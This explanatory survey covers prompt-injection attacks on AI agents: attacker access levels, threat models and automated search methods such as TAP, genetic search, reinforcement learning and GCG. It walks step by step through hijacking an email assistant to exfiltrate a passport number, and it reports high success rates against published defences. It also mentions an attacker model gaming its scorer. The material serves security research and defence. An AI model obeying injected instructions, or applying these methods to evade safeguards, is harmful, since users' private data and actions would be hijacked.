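# White-box, black-box and blind attacker access to deployed AI agents

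## Prompt injection and what an attacker can know, change and see

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. An attacker places text, called the injection, where the model will read it, and the model follows it as an instruction although neither the user nor the developer gave it. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling tools, such as an email account, a browser or a command shell. The software around the model, called its harness, supplies the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the tools, the message format, the permissions and any filters. In a direct injection, the attacker types into the chat as a user. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the text in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else, such as a web page, a shared document or an email.

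OWASP, a foundation that ranks software security risks, has put prompt injection at the top of its list for language-model applications since the first edition in 2023. The problem is still open. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes the indirect form as an evolving threat rather than a problem engineers solve once.

A model can end up obeying instructions in an email because it receives all its input as one long sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). The harness builds this sequence by joining the system prompt, the user's request and every tool result, with special markers to show where each part begins. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) point out in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* that only these markers, and nothing in the model's architecture, separate the user's text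 from text in a stranger's email. The agent also works in a loop, reasoning about the task, calling a tool and reading the result before starting again, so text from one tool result can shape the next tool call.

For example, a user might ask an email assistant to summarise her unread mail. The assistant calls its mail-reading tool and gets back five messages, four from colleagues and one from an attacker. The attacker's message contains an instruction to send private information to his address. The attack fails if the assistant only writes the summary, and succeeds if it also calls its mail-sending tool with the user's data, whatever the summary looks like. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a similar test, which uses an invented conversation where the user has mentioned something like a passport number, followed by a request to summarise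 the latest email, which the attacker wrote.

### What a threat model has to settle

A threat model describes what an attacker can do. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's report on its own models, separates what the attacker controls, knows and has access to. A threat model should also list separately what the attacker sees after an attempt, because that determines whether the attacker can learn from a failure.

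The attacker in the example controls the subject and body of one email. *CounterSteer* (2026) sets a more general limit, under which the attacker reaches the model only through tool results and cannot change the system prompt, the user's message, the tool definitions or the model's text-generation settings. Within that limit, researchers give attackers different amounts of control. In *On Task, Off Track* (2026), the attacker may insert text at designated places in a document but may not delete or reorder the existing text. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) gives much more control to an automated attacker that OpenAI trained to find injections, letting it rewrite one whole tool response or a small set of unprivileged files. An attacker who supplies an entire search result can also choose the text around the injection, which someone commenting under another person's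 article cannot do.

An attacker may know about the task, the defence, or both. Hofer and colleagues distinguish an attacker who knows the exact request and the state of the mailbox from one who knows only that the target is some kind of email assistant, and who must therefore write an injection that works across many requests. They rightly treat knowledge of the task as independent of access to the model, since an attacker may have the model's weights without knowing what the user will ask, or know the user's habits well without having any access to the model.

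Tests often give the attacker a lot of knowledge about the task. The attack generator in *On Task, Off Track* receives the user's request, the surrounding content, an accepted answer and the benchmark's criteria for judging the result. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) studies attacks that get a single attempt, but the generator may still see the user's task, the agent's public role and the name and description of the tool that the attacker wants called. In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) give their attacker the user's task and the goal of the injection. They call the setting deliberately permissive, note that a real attacker rarely knows the deployment, and warn that their success rates do not estimate real-world risk.

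Security researchers conventionally follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which assumes that the attacker knows how the system works, so that its safety does not rest on secrecy. Hofer and colleagues accordingly give the attacker the prompt templates and the full descriptions of the tools. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants attacked a simulated email assistant much like the one above. The organisers told participants which defences were running and how they worked, but withheld the system prompt, the exact names of the tool and its arguments, and the delimiters that one defence put around untrusted text.

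The same contest shows why what the attacker sees after an attempt needs its own entry. Participants could not read the assistant's output, but they got feedback on each objective: whether the assistant retrieved the email, whether the email got past the defence, and whether the assistant called the tool with the right arguments. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the organisers received 461,640 submissions. The sender of a real malicious email gets no such feedback. Damianakis and Psounis's attacker sees more than the participants did, receiving a verdict of success or failure and a transcript of the agent's tool calls and visible replies after every attempt. By contrast, *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) tests injections that the attacker chooses before seeing any output and never revises.

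### Preparation and delivery

Access can matter both during preparation, when the attacker drafts and tests the text, and at delivery, when the attacker plants the finished text where the victim's agent may read it. Much confusion comes from failing to distinguish the two.

In the mail example, suppose the assistant is a product that anyone can sign up for. The attacker opens an account, fills a mailbox with ordinary-looking messages, sends himself drafts of the injection and watches what the assistant does with each. This account gives him a shadow agent, his own copy of the target, which he can query as often as the provider allows. He then sends the best draft to the real user. After that, he may have no way to see whether she opened the assistant that day, whether it read his message or whether it complied.

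Research on image classifiers drew this distinction before agents existed. In *SoK*, a survey of 164 attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) define query access as the ability to send the target test inputs before the final one, and they treat the detail of its responses separately. In their most restrictive setting, the attacker can only communicate one way, through an unwitting victim, as when malware must evade a classifier that its author cannot query. Indirect injections are delivered in a similar way. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) notes that the attacker need not interact with the agent when it acts, and *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) adds that the attacker cannot control whether or when an agent reads the planted content. Shi and colleagues define access for the period in which the attacker crafts the injection, so their definition does not specify what the attacker sees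 afterwards.

Interpreting an attack's success rate requires knowing how closely the copy used in preparation matched the target at delivery. In GPT-Red's training, the match is exact. The attacker tests drafts at a fixed position in a particular agent's run and submits a final version, which the system inserts at the same position before letting the agent continue. A stranger's shadow agent may differ from the victim's agent in its system prompt, tools, filters, model version and the other messages in the mailbox. A success rate measured with an exact match is therefore a guide to the stranger's success rate only to the extent that these differences don't matter.

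### The four levels of access

White-box access means the attacker has the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. The attacker can run the model, inspect its internal states and compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the probability of a given output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it.

With black-box access, also called query access, the attacker can send inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the internals. Customers of a hosted model have this kind of access.

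Grey-box access lies between the two. The attacker can send queries and gets back some numerical signal, such as the probability the model assigned to each token or an estimate of the loss (a number that falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants). *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) divides the levels of access in the same way.

Blind access describes the delivery of an attack, where the attacker plants an injection and never learns whether the target agent read it or complied. It can be combined with any of the other three types of access, so it isn't simply a level below black-box access. For example, an attacker may prepare an injection using the full weights of the model the target uses, but have no way to see what happens after emailing it.

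These terms do not have fixed meanings in the literature, and "black-box" varies the most. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) divides black-box access into a version with token scores and a version with generated text only; the first is grey-box access under the definitions above. Wallace and colleagues also describe GPT-Red's access as black-box, although it often receives token log-likelihoods and sometimes the agent's full run. *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classes an attacker who observes the model's responses as grey-box, and one who can only supply input as black-box. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses "black-box" for an attacker with no access to the target model at all. A "black-box" success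 rate is therefore hard to interpret without checking what information the attacker received, since one paper's attacker may have read token probabilities after every draft while another's wrote the injection without any access to the model.

### What the attacker is trying to maximise

Shi and colleagues state the attacker's problem as an optimisation: choose the injection with the highest expected success over private data and user requests that the attacker does not know. In simplified notation:

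$$t^{*} = \arg\max_{t \in T}\; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P,\; u \sim U}\big[\, S\big(A(p, u, t),\, p\big) \,\big]$$

Here $t$ is the text of the injection, and $T$ is the set of texts the attacker can plant. The private data in the session is $p$, for example the passport number, and $u$ is what the user asks for. $P$ and $U$ are the data and requests that might occur, with their probabilities. $A(p, u, t)$ is everything the agent does given that data, request and injection, including its tool calls. $S$ equals 1 if those actions send $p$ to the attacker and 0 otherwise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all cases, and $\arg\max$ picks the text with the highest average.

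The average is needed because the attacker has to write a single email before he knows which case he will meet. Suppose that 70% of users ask for a summary and 30% ask something else about their mail. One injection works in 60% of the summary cases and never otherwise, which gives 42% overall. Another works in 45% of cases whatever the request, so it is the better choice. An attacker who knew a summary was coming would choose the first. Knowing the task narrows $P$ and $U$, and it can change which injection is best as well as how often it works. The private data also makes the problem harder, as Google notes, because the injection has to extract whatever sensitive information is in the conversation without naming it in advance.

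Nobody can compute the true average, so the attacker estimates it from a sample. He invents conversations and requests, tries the injection in each and counts the successes. Shi and colleagues use a training set as the sample and an automated rater to judge success. The levels of access differ in how much of $A$ the attacker can evaluate on such a sample.

A white-box attacker can evaluate all of the model's part in $S$. Because $S$ is either 0 or 1, it doesn't show which changes to the injection bring the attack closer to success, so he works with a smoother substitute. Hofer and colleagues use the probability that the model begins a chosen reply, such as an announcement that it will do what the injection asks. With the weights, he can compute both that probability and its gradient with respect to every token of the injection. The weights do not include the harness, though, so if he has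 to guess the system prompt or the tool names, his exact results may be for a slightly different agent from the one he attacks.

Grey-box access gives the attacker the value of such a substitute but not its gradient. The attacker can tell which of two failed drafts came closer to working, but has to find improvements by trial and error.

A black-box attacker sees only samples of $A$, that is, what the agent did on each run. The attacker can estimate $S$ by counting successes, but this takes many runs when successes are rare. An injection that works in 3 runs out of 100 has a better than even chance of failing twenty times in a row ($0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$), and the attacker then can't distinguish it from one that never works. Search methods therefore often use a second language model to grade each failed response for partial progress. This recovers some of the missing signal, but the attacker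 has to trust the grader.

An attacker who has no access to the target while preparing can compute none of this for the real $A$. He can still run the whole calculation on a shadow agent, $A'$, using his own guesses at $P$ and $U$, to find the best injection for $A'$. That injection may or may not transfer, that is, work well on $A$ too. If he is also blind at delivery, he never sees the outcome in the victim's session, so he can't use it to correct his guesses.

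The formula also assumes that the agent reads the email. The attacker's overall chance of success is the probability that the agent reads it multiplied by the expected success once it has, and the email's wording can affect both. In two of the four levels of the *LLMail-Inject* contest, the assistant searched the mailbox for messages relevant to the user's question, so the search had to return the attacker's email before its instructions could have any effect. Abdelnabi and colleagues report that some teams wrote the subject line to get the email retrieved and put the injection in the body.

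## Query access: rewriting an injection after watching the agent respond

An attacker with query access can keep improving an injection by testing each draft and reading the response. Nasr and colleagues divide this cycle into four steps. The attacker proposes injections, scores what the agent does with each, selects the most promising and uses the results to update the next proposals. The loop ends when an injection works or the queries run out. Methods differ mainly in who writes the proposals, which can be a language model or a person, and in how much of the agent's response is available for scoring.

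### Tree search with an attacker model and a judge model

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which Mehrotra and colleagues published in 2023, automates the whole loop. They built it for jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden content out of a chat model, but the same procedure can search for injections. One language model, the attacker model, writes the drafts. Another, the judge model, grades them. Against the email assistant from the earlier example, a search would run like this:

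1. The attacker model receives the goal, such as getting the assistant to send the user's passport number to an outside address, along with the current draft and the history of earlier attempts. It writes several different revisions, which become branches of a tree.
2. The judge model reads the revisions before the target does and discards any that no longer pursue the goal. This saves queries.
3. The program puts each remaining draft into an email and runs the assistant on a mailbox that contains it.
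4. The judge model scores each response from 1 to 10. An assistant that ignores the injection gets a low score, and one that looks up the passport number but stops before sending it gets a higher one. If a draft achieves the goal, the search ends.
5. The program keeps the highest-scoring drafts, up to a fixed number, and returns to step 1 with those drafts and their histories.

Suppose the program keeps ten drafts and asks for four revisions of each. In a full round, it gets forty candidates, sends the target at most forty queries and again keeps ten drafts. It keeps several because the draft with the best score now may be one that no revision can improve. The program needs only the text of the target's responses, unlike gradient search, which needs the weights.

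*Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in TAP and similar methods, which restart the search for every new case and discard the information gained about the target while attacking the previous one.

### Genetic search, reinforcement learning and human testers

A genetic search keeps a pool of drafts instead of a tree. In Nasr and colleagues' version, a language model reads a few earlier drafts, some the best so far and others chosen at random, and writes new ones. A critic model scores the agent's visible response to each draft from 1 to 10, and the writing model sees both the response and the score in later rounds. The program stores the best draft for each combination of length and diversity, so one successful style can't replace all the others. The researchers also tried a simpler genetic algorithm and doubt that the choice matters much.

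Reinforcement learning goes further by changing the attacker model's own weights to favour what has scored well. In the same study, the attacker model had five attempts per session, saw the output and score after each one, and ran 32 sessions for each case. Against one defence, its first drafts were simple and failed completely. About midway through training a few partly worked, and it then improved quickly. It also learned to exploit the scoring. When the goal was to make the target print a certain phrase, it raised its score by repeating a string many times. This works because of a quirk of language models and is little evidence about the defence, so the researchers checked all reported attacks by hand.

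Wang and colleagues report that this kind of training usually takes tens of thousands of queries to the target, and that the trained attacker often does poorly against a different model. Their own system, PIMiner, is designed to learn from experience without training any weights. After each batch of attacks, a language model reviews the successes and failures and updates a library of written strategies, recording which models and tasks each one suits and when it fails. For a new case, PIMiner selects a few relevant strategies and then revises a draft over about ten attempts. On 30 test cases from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks for tool-using agents, it succeeded in 86.7% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5. These rates are rough, since a single case changes them by over three points. They suggest that an attacker who has practised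 elsewhere may need very few queries to the system he wants to attack.

People can also carry out the whole loop by hand. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants typed an injection into a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and revised their text. Shorter successful injections earned more points, so participants had a reason to keep experimenting after their first success.

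### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

The study tested whether defences that stop known injections also stop an attacker who adapts to them. The researchers attacked 12 published defences, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in the original reports.

Three of these defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds wording optimised to resist jailbreaks. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign train the model on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are separate detectors that screen text for injections. Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about.

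The attackers had different levels of access. The gradient attack, which the researchers used only on RPO, was white-box. The reinforcement-learning attacks were grey-box because they used the target's perplexity on the attacker's chosen text, a measure of how improbable that text is under the model. The attacker model in those attacks also received the methods section of each defence's paper. The genetic search used the agent's output and, against detectors, the detector's verdict and confidence score as well. The human participants saw reasoning and tool calls, but the organisers did not tell them which models they were attacking or that a defence might be running.

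The researchers ran the genetic search on 80 AgentDojo cases, with at most 800 queries per case. The table below gives attack success rates in per cent, first for the benchmark's fixed injection template and then for the search.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Meta SecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 30 → 100 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 0 → 47 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 |
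| Prompt sandwiching | 21 → 95 | 0 → 69 | 25 → 100 | 4 → 99 |
| Protect AI | 15 → 90 | 0 → 81 | 31 → 94 | 6 → 94 |
| PIGuard | 0 → 71 | 0 → 49 | 1 → 61 | 0 → 64 |
| PromptGuard | 26 → 94 | 0 → 75 | 35 → 99 | 4 → 95 |
| Model Armor | 28 → 90 | 0 → 56 | 33 → 82 | 4 → 82 |
| MELON | 0 → 89 | 0 → 71 | 23 → 95 | 0 → 84 |

Meta SecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, so the top right entry shows that defence on its own. The search succeeded 96% of the time, whereas the model's developers had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

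Nasr and colleagues report that attack success against Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching rose from as low as 1% to above 95%, but their table shows that the results depend on the model. The 1% comes from combining Spotlighting with Meta SecAlign, which already resists the fixed template. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same template succeeded 28% of the time despite Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the search succeeded in only 47% of cases. The researchers believe a larger budget would break this combination too, but they didn't test it.

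The fixed template scored 0% against GPT-5 Mini with every defence and with none, so those results could not show which defences were useful. The search produced rates from 47% to 81%.

Reinforcement learning broke the remaining four defences. It succeeded in every case tested against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, and in 98% of cases against RPO, where the gradient attack had succeeded in 96%. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker had to make the model do a different classification task from the user's. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as a model without the defence.

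Successful searches were often short. The median number of queries to the first success was 13 against Gemini 2.5 Pro with no added defence. Against GPT-5 Mini it was 58, or 110 with MELON added. These medians exclude failed searches. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, so an attacker using this method would usually gain little from making more than a few hundred.

The researchers compared the search with people on 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and at least one participant succeeded in every one. The comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred of them attacked each scenario independently while the search ran once. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The success rate per submission was also low, ranging from 0% to 2.4% across models on the scenario with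 MELON. The humans' 100% success rate therefore reflects many failed attempts by a large crowd and at least one success per scenario. That is realistic for a popular product that many people attack, but it doesn't show what one person can do.

### Knowing the defence

MELON makes it possible to separate knowledge of a defence from access to a model. It runs the agent twice. It records every tool call during the first run, which is normal, and in the second it replaces the user's request with an instruction to summarise the tool outputs. Calls that served the user's request should then disappear, so MELON treats any call that appears in both runs as the result of an injection.

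The search succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without any information about how the defence worked. By chance, it had found injections that triggered the tool call in the first run but not in the second. The researchers then gave the attacker full knowledge of MELON's paper and implementation. The attacker model quickly began to write injections that applied only when the task was not summarising, and success rose to 95%.

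Both attackers could query the same defended model, so the 19-point difference between them came from knowledge of the defence. Repeated queries accounted for most of the gain over the fixed template, which had succeeded 23% of the time in this setting. An operator who kept MELON's design secret would still have faced a 76% success rate. This result covers only one defence on one model, though, and secrecy might help more with a mechanism that is harder to get past by luck.

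### What richer feedback is worth

The least an attacker can learn from an attempt is whether it succeeded. An attacker can also learn this from a live target if the hijacked agent contacts them. Nasr and colleagues argue that a search guided only by a yes-or-no score is little more than random guessing. They also found log-probabilities unhelpful as a score in their genetic search, so they used the agent's written output and a critic model.

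An attacker who sees the agent's full reply learns more about why an injection failed than one who sees only a yes-or-no score, which is the same for every kind of failure. The agent may leave the injection out of its summary, which calls for a more prominent injection. It may warn the user about a suspicious email, which calls for a better disguise, or begin the attacker's task and get an argument wrong, which calls for a small correction.

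*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns such differences into an explicit diagnosis. After each attempt, a rule-based program checks the agent's tool calls and their effects, and looks for words that indicate a refusal. It labels the attempt a success, a partial success, detected or ignored, and adds a short written explanation. An optimiser model then revises the injection using the diagnosis and the record of earlier attempts. The search starts with disguises from a public red-teaming contest, and first tries those that worked best on earlier targets.

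IterInject succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in 47.8% of 510 AgentDojo cases, compared with 32.9% for the benchmark's fixed prompts and 39.2% for AgentVigil, an earlier automated search that makes generic changes to its drafts. IterInject also beat AgentVigil on two of the other three models but scored slightly lower on GLM-5.1, with 17.5% against 18.2%. These comparisons are between complete methods, so the diagnosis may not explain the difference.

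A second experiment tested the parts of the method separately and together, using Qwen3.5-27B on another benchmark, InjecAgent. For goals that involved a directly harmful action, the benchmark's own prompts never succeeded. Revising them repeatedly raised success to 18%, and starting from a good disguise without revision raised it to 24%. Doing both raised it to 67%. Adding the full history of attempts raised this only to 69%, but for attacks that had to find private data and then send it out, the history raised success from 34% to 60%. This is probably because a two-step attack can fail at either step, and the optimiser can see from the history which step an earlier draft had already solved. None of these versions replaced the diagnosis with a simple yes or no, so the value of the four labels themselves remains unknown.

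Chen and colleagues also attacked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and fully achieved 5 of 9 goals, but none of the three that required a lasting change to files. The plain instruction achieved one goal, as did a disguise written in a single attempt. The researchers had replaced the Claude model with MiniMax-M2.1 and set the harness to approve every action automatically, so the result is weak evidence about the product as Anthropic ships it.

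Feedback helps an attacker little if the agent can't act on the injection. When Chen and colleagues turned on an AgentDojo defence that filters which tools the agent may use, all three attack methods' success rates against DeepSeek fell to 0.4%. Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the agent settles on its plan before reading any untrusted text, because attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. They caution that such defences suit only some tasks and noticeably reduce what the agent can do.

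Numerical feedback can show progress that the visible answer hides. Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *JevBreak*, attacked seven decision models, which choose one answer from a fixed list and return a probability for each option. The attacker could only add text to the end of the evidence under review, and wanted one particular wrong answer. Writing $p(a)$ for the probability of option $a$ and $t$ for the answer the attacker wants, their search tries to increase

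$$\log p(t) - \log \max_{a \neq t} p(a)$$

This score is negative while another option leads and positive once the target leads. Suppose a draft gives the target a probability of 0.02 and the leading option 0.90, for a score of about −3.8. The next draft gives 0.10 and 0.80, for a score of about −2.1. The model's answer is the same both times, so an attacker who saw only the answer would see two identical failures. Some of the services round probabilities to two decimal places, so the target can show as 0.00 for many drafts in a row. While the target stays below 0.01, the search instead rewards drafts that lower the leading option's probability or spread the probabilities more evenly.

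The search produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer in 31.6% to 99.4% of attacks on initially correct decisions, depending on the model, and the median successful attack took 17 to 72 queries. Nine fixed templates averaged 6.3% to 33.1%. Besides seeing the probabilities, the search had more queries and used text tailored to each case. Birur and colleagues say that isolating the value of the probabilities would require a comparison with a search that has the same budget but sees only the model's answer.

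They came closest to that by attacking what appears to be the same OpenAI model through two interfaces. The attack succeeded 88.2% of the time through an interface that returned probabilities. It succeeded 76.5% of the time through an ordinary chat interface, where the attacker had to estimate probabilities by asking nine times and counting the answers, and each success cost about seven times as much. The interfaces also differed in their instructions and in how the model produced its answers, so the probabilities may explain only part of the 12-point gap. The attack kept most of its success rate even when the interface didn't return probabilities. Decision models don't call tools, so the figures may not carry over to agents.

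### Learning or just trying again

An attacker who makes many attempts can succeed without learning anything. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an injection that failed once may work the next time. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{k}$$

With $p$ at 5%, fifteen attempts give a 54% chance. A rising success rate over many attempts therefore doesn't show that feedback helped.

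Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, built a benchmark that helps separate these effects. In each of its 21 scenarios, an attacker model controls one piece of content, such as a vendor's email or part of a meeting transcript. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees the defending model's earlier responses. The defending model starts a fresh session every round, just as an attacker with an account could open a new session for each draft. The researchers used three models in both roles and ran 945 contests. The defending models had no real tools, and an attack succeeded if the defending model produced a forbidden output, such as a protected password or an approval the rules did not allow.

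The table below shows the percentage of contests the attacker had won by each round, for each defending model.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 6.7 | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 16.8 | 11.4 |

The success rate rose from 0.3% in the first round to 11.4% by round 15 and was still rising, so an evaluation that stopped after the first round would have found almost nothing. Repetition alone could explain the rise. At 0.3% per attempt, fifteen independent attempts would succeed only about 4.7% of the time, but that first-round rate is based on just three successes. The data also allow a true rate of 0.9%, at which fifteen attempts would succeed about 13% of the time.

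In a separate experiment on three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues gave all attackers 15 attempts but hid the earlier attempts and responses from half of them. Attackers who could see the history won 13 of 36 contests, while those who couldn't won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model approved code that the attacker had repaired, but 11 against none is still a large difference. The sample is small, and the true success rate without the history could be nearly 10%. Even so, this is the best evidence here that attackers do better when they can see the agent's responses than when they make the same number of attempts without seeing them.

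Some attackers make better use of the history than others. Across the 945 contests, Claude Opus 4.6 won 16.8% as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro 12.1% and GPT-5.4 5.4%, with the same information and number of rounds. Some of this difference may reflect how often each model refuses to write attacks. Defending models also had different weaknesses. In a follow-up with 60 contests per defending model, Claude Opus 4.6 leaked a previous user's secret in 30 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3, while Gemini accepted forged reviewer scores in 26 and Opus in none. An attacker with query access can find out which weakness the target has.

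The fresh sessions also help the attacker. In another set of three scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 57.4% to 31.5% when the defending model remembered earlier rounds, with the attacker's instructions unchanged. A provider that linked one person's attempts across sessions might get some of the same benefit, but the experiment tested only the model's own memory.

An attacker's search stops at the first injection that works, so that success may be partly luck. Birur and colleagues guard against this by requiring every successful injection to work again in a new query. Jain and colleagues measured the problem by resending the attacker's messages from 62 successful contests, unchanged and in the same order, to the same models. The attacks succeeded again in 67% of trials overall, but in only 44% against Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the failures may be due to the replay itself, which used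 a more general system prompt and a stricter test of success.

A search's success rate is usually the share of cases in which at least one draft worked at least once. A draft that worked once may fail when the attacker sends it to a real user, so the chance that the real attack works is lower. The attacker can raise that chance by using more queries beforehand to test the best drafts many times, then choosing the most reliable one instead of the first to succeed.

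## White-box access: what gradients add, and whether attacks transfer to closed models

An attacker who has downloaded a model's weights can test drafts of an attack on their own hardware, as often as they like and without any provider noticing. They can also measure how close each draft came to working and compute gradients, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. The best-known gradient-based attack is greedy coordinate gradient search (GCG). Zou and colleagues published it in 2023 as a jailbreak, and other researchers later adapted it to prompt injection.

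### How greedy coordinate gradient search works

GCG leaves the attacker's instruction in plain words and adds a short string of tokens next to it. By the end of the search, these tokens usually look like gibberish. Against the email assistant from the earlier examples, a search would run like this:

1. The attacker chooses a target output, which is the text he wants the model's reply to begin with. Usually it announces that the assistant will do what the injection asks.
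2. He adds 20 arbitrary tokens after his instruction and places the result in a complete input, with a system prompt, a user request and a mailbox.
3. The program runs the model and computes the loss, which measures how improbable the target output is after that input.
4. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each of the 20 positions. This gives an estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, of how the loss would change if that token stood there.
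5. It keeps the 256 most promising tokens for each position, which makes 5,120 possible swaps, and draws 512 of them at random. Each candidate differs from the current text by one token.
6. It runs the model on all 512 candidates, computes their true losses, keeps the candidate with the lowest loss and returns to step 4. This is the greedy pick.

For an input $x$ and a target output of $m$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_m$, the loss is

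$$L(x) = -\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log P(y_j \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

Each term measures how improbable one target token is, given the input and the target tokens before it. Suppose the target has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, which gives a loss of about 2.4. A swap that raises the second probability to 0.4 lowers the loss to about 1.7.

*May I have your Attention?* (Pandya, Labunets and colleagues, 2025) ran GCG for 500 steps with these settings, taken from earlier tests of two defences. That comes to 256,000 loss evaluations for each injection. Trying every combination would be impossible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ different 20-token strings.

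Gradient attacks need some changes to work on agents. Hofer and colleagues optimized for either the exact tool call or a sentence announcing the action. Targeting the sentence succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with 5% for the tool call, probably because a tool call is long and fails if one character is wrong. On office tasks, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time with optimized tokens on both sides of the instruction, 8% with all of them before it and 3% with all of them after it. The attacker delivers text, which the target model may split into different tokens from those the search chose, so the researchers discarded any candidate that changed when converted to text and back.

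### Why gradients help less with text than with images

A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its embedding. If the token at position $i$ has embedding $e_a$, the gradient gives this estimate of the effect of replacing it with a token whose embedding is $e_b$:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot \nabla_{e_i} L$$

The estimate assumes that the loss changes in a straight line between the two embeddings, which is reliable only over short distances. Someone attacking an image classifier can stay within short distances by changing each pixel slightly, recomputing the gradient and repeating. Text doesn't allow this because there is no token halfway between two words, so each swap is a jump over which the loss may not follow a straight line. A swap predicted to lower the loss by 0.6 might actually raise it by 0.3. The greedy pick filters out such swaps, but each one wastes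 a candidate.

Pandya and colleagues tested how much the gradient contributes to GCG by comparing the ordinary attack with a version that proposed random token swaps. Both versions used the same starting tokens, number of steps and number of candidates on 50 text-processing examples. The average difference between their best losses was close to zero. Individual runs differed widely, and this spread shrank as the researchers averaged over more runs. The starting tokens therefore mattered a great deal, and comparing one run of each version could have favoured either.

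Hofer and colleagues found the same with agents. On two groups of AgentDojo tasks, random swaps succeeded about 33% of the time and gradient-guided swaps about 25%.

Both experiments show that the gradient added little once the attacker could read the loss, which grey-box access can also provide. They do not show that access to the model is useless, because the random versions still computed the exact loss for every candidate.

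### Gradient search against a language model that writes injections

Hofer and colleagues also compared GCG with TAP, the tree search from the previous section. In each of AgentDojo's four domains (office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging), they paired five user tasks with each of four attacker goals, for 80 pairs in total. They ran each search four times per pair and tested every resulting injection six times. A fixed program checked whether the agent had carried out the attacker's goal.

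GCG adjusted 30 tokens over 800 steps, with 256 candidates per step. TAP used GPT-5 to write drafts and GPT-5-mini to grade them, with settings that allowed roughly a hundred drafts per search. Both attacks had a single-task version, tailored to one pair, and a universal version, which produced a reusable wrapper for any goal. The researchers developed the universal wrappers on 18 separately assembled pairs, none from the travel domain.

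The table gives average success rates in per cent. Qwen3-4B is a small open-weight model. GPT-5 is closed, so the researchers could only send it injections they had developed with GCG on open models.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, single-task | 23.0 | below 1 |
| GCG, universal | 24.1 | below 1 |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6 | 4.5 |
| TAP, universal | 45.2 | 4.7 |

TAP, which doesn't use the weights, succeeded almost twice as often as GCG on Qwen3-4B. GCG still did better than simply stating the goal, which worked about 11% of the time on average (about 25% on Slack tasks, 20% on banking tasks and almost never elsewhere). TAP's lead varied by domain, and universal GCG did at least as well on office tasks.

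TAP was also faster, taking about 0.6 hours for a single-task search, compared with 1.5 hours for GCG on one high-end graphics processor. Universal attacks took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 hours with GCG, because GCG had to work through all 18 pairs. These times understate the computing TAP needs, since GPT-5 ran on OpenAI's computers.

TAP's advantage depended heavily on which model wrote the drafts. With GPT-5-mini in place of GPT-5, single-task TAP fell to 36.6% on Qwen3-4B and universal TAP to 10.7%, less than half of universal GCG's rate. GPT-5-mini also refused some requests to write an injection, and sometimes wrote one that warned the target not to trust it. GCG needs no attacker model, so refusals can't stop it. The result suggests that TAP beats gradient search when a strong model writes the drafts, which is still bad for defenders because anyone can pay for access to a strong model.

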